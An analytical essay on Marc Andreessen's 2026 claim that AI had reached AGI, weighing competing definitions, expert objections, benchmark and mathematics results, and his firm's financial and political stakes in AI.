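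In October, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

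The AGI clause lapsed on 27 April 2026, three weeks before the Rogan episode. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published that day, its payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this to mean that the clause was gone. Brockman confirmed it at the Astra launch. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, according to the account Siegler quotes.

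When Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced an AGI era at a press briefing in September 2026, he could not have been trying to get the company out of its payments to Microsoft. That would have been a natural suspicion a year earlier. He also didn't have to convince a panel of experts, whereas in 2025 OpenAI would have needed evidence that outsiders accepted.

### Who says not yet, and what they think is missing

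On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of his "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. This implies he did not think it had already arrived. A year earlier, he had found that AI could not learn new skills over a long period or do some kinds of visual reasoning.

Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He thinks the missing ability is original discovery. He has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test fits his definition of AGI, which covers the full range of human abilities, including Einstein's. But almost no human would pass it, so an AI could fail and still be as smart as most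 people.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not think AI can yet replace the best human AI researchers. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That second milestone is very close to what Andreessen said had already happened, so even forecasters who expect extremely fast progress think it has not happened yet.

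Marcus and his co-authors object more broadly that language models lack lasting goals, struggle with long projects and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, also listed ten things that AI should be able to do. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, the list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

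The list mixes common abilities with rare ones. Most adults can laugh at the right moments, but very few could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and Forrester reasonably objects that some of the items look more like superintelligence than AGI. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the video game item is within reach, although those games are much smaller than commercial ones.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, thinks language models are the wrong approach. He said in April that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He thinks they lack an internal model of the world that would let them try out actions and plan. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him as saying that the true mark of intelligence is solving problems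 "you've not been trained to solve". His company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative, so he has a stake in the argument too. He also dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence quite specialised, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

François Chollet says AI still can't learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Before any model had solved ARC-AGI-3, one of the developers of its games said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AGI could be ruled out as long as the benchmark remained unsolved, but that solving it wouldn't prove AGI existed. By that rule, Andreessen was wrong in May, and Astra's scores in September removed one objection without establishing that AGI had arrived. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet.

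The economist Basil Halperin looks for signs of AGI in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres. But he told Roytburg that the release of Astra barely moved them. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about how smart the models are, because AI could match people's abilities years before companies had reorganised to use it.

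None of these people was answering Andreessen. Marcus was replying to Chen and colleagues and then to Huang. Rohit Yadav, the editor of Analytics Drift, did reply to Andreessen's April post, citing a collection of more than 9,800 predictions that put AGI at around 2040. Yadav isn't an AI researcher, and a collection that large can easily include many forecasts that are years out of date.

### What the autumn's mathematics changes

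On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

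This answers part of an earlier objection by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who had played down AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, so obscurity can't explain why it stayed open. They also argued that the models mostly searched and recombined existing techniques. That could be true of the new proof too, but much of human mathematics works the same way.

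The proof is also relevant to the third level of evidence in the *Nature* comment, revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues didn't claim that AI had reached that level, but in mathematics it now arguably has. Claude also writes code and discusses legal questions, so its proof is harder to dismiss than a chess program's wins.

But mathematics, like programming, is unusually easy to check, so success there doesn't show that a model can run a project or judge a business plan. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the way, though Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

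OpenAI got its October results with less guidance. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372 (about 9%). It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A model that makes progress on hundreds of open problems without expert guidance is more than an assistant, but people still chose the problems.

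Some mathematicians doubt that solving famous problems is the right measure even within mathematics. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

How much the proof matters for AGI depends heavily on the definition. It adds nothing under the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. It also doesn't help a model meet Legg's minimal standard, because people can't typically prove the Riemann hypothesis. It matters most under Hassabis's definition. It can't support Andreessen's date for AGI, because the proof came six months after the episode and from a later Claude than the one he named.

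### Disagreements about the word and about the facts

One way to tell whether two people disagree about facts is to have them describe what AI can do without using the word "AGI". If their descriptions match, they disagree only about what the word means. Chen and Legg might well agree that frontier models can solve olympiad problems but are poor at learning a job over several months. They would still disagree about whether that weakness rules out general intelligence.

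| Who | What would count as AGI | What the dispute is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human mental tasks, allowing for some gaps | The word: which gaps matter |
| Huang, March 2026 | AI that builds a billion-dollar company, however briefly | Both: few researchers accept the definition, and there was no known example |
| Brockman | AI that manages almost any intellectual task on a computer | The facts: how reliably Astra does this |
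| Legg | AI that can do whatever people typically can | The facts: whether testers could still find a missing ability |
| Hassabis | The full range of human abilities, including Einstein's | The word: whether the bar should be so high |
| LeCun | He rejects the term | The facts: whether language models can plan and understand the physical world |

Feser thinks intelligence requires a grasp of meaning that no computer could have. He could therefore agree with Chen about everything a model does and about what "AGI" should mean, and still deny that the model has any intelligence.

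Andreessen's definition of AGI, "as smart as a person", is close to how many people use the term. But his reason for thinking that AI had met it was that AI gives a better answer than almost any expert 99% of the time, and the *Nature* comment gives that claim little support. Chen and colleagues make the much weaker claim that AI is intelligent in the way that individual people are, mistakes included.

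## What Andreessen's firm had at stake, and how the claim was received

Andreessen's firm, a16z, owns part of at least two of the four companies whose models he said had reached AGI. *The Power Brokers*, published in the firm's newsletter, lists OpenAI and xAI among its holdings in the 15 most valuable private companies. Anthropic isn't listed, and it is valuable enough that a stake would almost certainly have appeared. Google is a public company, so the list doesn't cover it, and the firm's known link to it is indirect, through Waymo, the self-driving car company that Google's parent controls.

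### The firm's money

In the spring of 2026, a16z was one of several investors that led OpenAI's latest funding round with SoftBank. Quartz's *OpenAI just closed the biggest funding round in Silicon Valley history* (2026) reported that the round raised $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and that OpenAI was expected to go public later in the year. The deal closed about seven weeks before Andreessen told Rogan that OpenAI's newest model was as smart as a person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's contribution depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. An investor's remark on a podcast would meet neither condition, but enthusiasm about AI makes it easier to sell shares.

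The firm had even more money at stake in his claim about programmers. It was the largest outside shareholder in Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. In April, Elon Musk's SpaceX had an agreement to acquire Cursor for $60 billion, which would make the firm's stake of roughly 10% worth about $6 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Thrive Poised to Gain From SpaceX’s Cursor Bid* (2026). When Analytics Drift criticised his April post, it put the firm's AI investments at "hundreds of millions" of dollars, about a tenth of what the Cursor stake alone would be worth at that price.

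The firm also had a lot of new money to invest. Garfinkle (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s shiny, new $15 billion*, reported in January that it had just raised over $15 billion. The firm said this took a little over three months, compared with 16 months for the average venture fund.

### "Universal basic superpowers"

Calfkicker's *Billionaire AI Investor Struggles To Name Any Benefits Of AI*, a mocking account of the episode, describes nearly two hours of talk about surveillance cameras, wealth taxes and California politics before Rogan invited Andreessen to make the case for AI. Andreessen called AI a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, and said it gives ordinary people "universal basic superpowers", a play on universal basic income. His examples included the chatbot that advised him when he had food poisoning, and AI feedback on sparring in Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

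The AGI claim makes this pitch more impressive, because an expert on call is more useful if it is as good as a human one. But Andreessen could have made most of his case for AI without the claim. Feedback on a sparring session, for example, can help someone who has no coach, even if a good coach would do better.

He also told Rogan that press coverage of AI was a moral panic, and he partly blamed AI companies, which he said were "almost running an anti-marketing campaign". He cited a poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor, which ranked AI 29th out of 39 voter concerns, as evidence that the public was less worried than the press.

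The ranking is real and comes from an online survey of 8,559 people that Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, ran in January 2026 and published in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). But the same slide shows that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion. Ranking 29th is therefore weak evidence that voters don't care about AI, since few politicians would conclude that about abortion.

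Other results in the report are worse for Andreessen. He more or less told Rogan's audience that AI won't cause widespread job losses. When leaders in government and technology say this, 67% of respondents distrust them and 26% trust them.

The report also warrants some caution. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls it a Democratic messaging document, and the report's last slides do test which videos about AI win the party more support. One sample script includes the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. The wording of the questions may also have inflated people's fears. In the poll, 56% said they were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned about job loss for any reason. The first group should be no larger than the second, so mentioning AI probably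 made people more anxious. These problems don't affect the ranking that Andreessen quoted.

A later poll supports Andreessen on voters' priorities. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, two weeks after the episode. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, yet 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. People can evidently think AI is extremely dangerous and still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries. That fits badly with a moral panic, but it doesn't suggest that voters share his optimism.

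### AGI without strict regulation

Andreessen opposes strict rules for AI, though his claim that machines now match people might seem to make them more urgent. He gave most of his reasons in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

His first reason is that AI has no desires. In the earlier essay he describes it as code that people build, own and control, and says it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also thinks regulation tends to help the wrong people. He borrows an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers got rich from. In his version, the Baptists are worried researchers, and the bootleggers are executives of large companies who want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. He also fears that China will win the AI race if America slows down. And he thinks delay kills people,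 because AI could prevent deaths from illness and accidents.

His emphasis was similar in a June interview, *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), in which he and Girishankar discuss how AI could spread access to expertise. Andreessen argues that many of the biggest barriers are institutional, including regulation and a lack of infrastructure, rather than technological.

These views are consistent with his claim about AGI, because a system can be smart without wanting anything, as Chen and colleagues' example of the oracle shows. The claim also strengthens his argument about delay. If a chatbot really is the best doctor in history, keeping it from patients for a year does more harm than withholding a mediocre one.

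But the claim strengthens the case for caution at least as much. A machine that answers better than almost any expert will help poisoners as well as patients, even if it has no desires of its own. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen replied that most such crimes are already illegal and that defenders can use AI too. That defence works best if the defenders get the AI first, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before anyone else. His toaster comparison is also less convincing now that he describes bots that work through the night and manage other bots, because such agents pursue their goals whether or not they "want" anything.

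Andreessen supports some regulation. The political group he funds wants light national rules that would override state laws. This would spare small companies from following fifty different sets of rules, but it would also remove the stricter rules now in force in states that have gone further than Congress.

### What the political money bought

By May 2026 a16z and its founders had put $115 million into the midterm elections, according to a New York Times count quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. That was more than better-known donors such as Elon Musk and George Soros had given. Of the total, $50 million went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports candidates friendly to AI. Another $47.5 million went to Fairshake, its counterpart for cryptocurrency, and $12 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's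 super PAC.

According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the filings behind November's coverage list $25 million each from Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz to Leading the Future. Together that is the same $50 million, so their support for the network doesn't seem to have grown after May, though the $115 million total may well have. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the network's largest donors. Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

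The two networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them.

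After that it mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

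Fairshake claimed winners in 86 of the 93 races it spent on, or 92%, but that rate means little because it mostly backed favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

The election results don't clearly show what voters thought of AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Republicans did badly generally, and Stan notes that most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If opposition to Andreessen's policies had been the main reason, those backed by Public First should have done better. The ballot measures are clearer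 evidence, at least about what people want built near their homes.

### What a financial stake proves

Analytics Drift suggests that anyone who hears a declaration of AGI should ask what the speaker needs them to believe, "and why today?" That's a fair question, but the answer can't show whether the declaration is true, because Andreessen would have had the same evidence for AGI if he had owned no shares.

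His investments may also be a result of his beliefs. Someone who thinks AI will soon match people has good reason to buy shares in AI companies, so the stake is some evidence that he is sincere. He also praised Anthropic, which funds the other side of his political fight and in which his firm has no known stake. If he had only wanted to promote his own holdings, he could have praised just OpenAI and xAI. But praising four competitors sounds more impartial than praising two, and a general boom in AI raises the value of nearly everything his firm owns.

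The stake does justify asking for evidence from people who don't share it. The best number in his favour, GPT-5.5's 85% against professionals, came from OpenAI. ARC Prize, which doesn't sell models, scored the same model below 1% on its games. The two tests measure very different things, and OpenAI used outside graders, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But a listener who saw only the numbers from companies that sell models would get much too optimistic a picture.

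His record as a forecaster is mixed. He saw the web's potential early and built a browser for it, and his 2011 essay on how software was "eating the world" has held up well. But in April 2013 he said of Google Glass, a computer worn like glasses, "You put it on and you say, yep, that's the future." He predicted that people would feel "naked and lonely" without it, and helped set up the Glass Collective, a fund for companies making Glass apps. Google dropped the product in 2015. One of the replies to his April post about AGI repeated the Glass quotation.

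Being wrong often is less of a problem for a venture capitalist than for most forecasters. The firm led an early investment in Cursor at a valuation of $400 million, and SpaceX's price for the company was 150 times that. Ignoring dilution from later rounds, one such success would cover the losses on 149 investments of the same size that lost everything. An investor can therefore do very well by getting excited about many companies, most of which fail, but this makes his excitement weak evidence that any one of them will succeed.

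A person's forecasting record matters most when nobody can check the claim yet. In 2013 people had to wait to see whether Google Glass would catch on, but anyone could test GPT-5.5 on the day Andreessen praised it.

### Sleepless programmers and "HR complaints"

Andreessen's remarks about workers drew far more response than his claim about AGI. A member of Congress and a prominent conservative replied to the remarks within days, while the technology press and talk shows took up the AGI claim more slowly and mostly without criticism. Common Dreams' long account of the backlash doesn't mention AGI.

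The trouble started with an example about graphic design. Andreessen described asking a designer for an animated screen, then for a different colour scheme, and then deciding that he preferred the original. He said the designer gets angry about the wasted time, while a bot cheerfully tries again and never gets drunk, sick or high. When Rogan added that it never gets depressed over a break-up, Andreessen replied that it "never files HR complaints".

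He had also talked about the "AI vampire", a programmer who stays up all night because 20 coding agents would sit idle during sleep. He said these programmers were "clearly not taking care of themselves" and were "absolutely ecstatic".

Critics took the remarks as contempt for people who want decent treatment at work. Some pointed out that employees use HR complaints to report sexual harassment, and the technology industry has had several well-known harassment cases. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, said the remarks showed why Washington should "tax agentic AI more than workers" and stop giving tax breaks for AI infrastructure. On the right, the commentator James Lindsay said he was "really sick of anti-human tech weirdos leading anything."

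It didn't help that, the day after the episode came out, Meta cut 8,000 jobs and Intuit announced that it would cut about 17% of its staff. The summary that a16z posted with the interview presents AI "less as replacement technology" than as a way to extend what people can do. That is hard to square with Andreessen's remarks about a bot that does the designer's work without complaining, since such a bot replaces the designer.

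The AGI claim itself met little resistance. TechRadar called it a "huge bombshell" and reported Andreessen's reasons without testing them. However, it contrasted him with Sam Altman, who had joked about the initials but not declared that OpenAI had reached AGI. Calfkicker covered the claim in one sentence.

Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster who had expected AGI to upend society by 2030, accepted Andreessen's claim that it had already arrived. According to Blaze Media, he saw many benefits, including free tutoring for a single mother's children and small firms that can compete with giants. But he said discernment would become extremely valuable once everyone had access to infinite information. He warned that people who had never learned to think critically would follow any advice from the machine because its arguments would be so well made.

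Beck's warning doesn't depend on AGI having arrived, since people in Shekar and colleagues' medical experiment already trusted wrong answers from a much weaker AI. Beck also gave a reason to believe Andreessen, saying that doctors and other professionals had come to rely on AI before the public noticed. But they may simply have found a useful assistant, like the programmers who stopped typing code.
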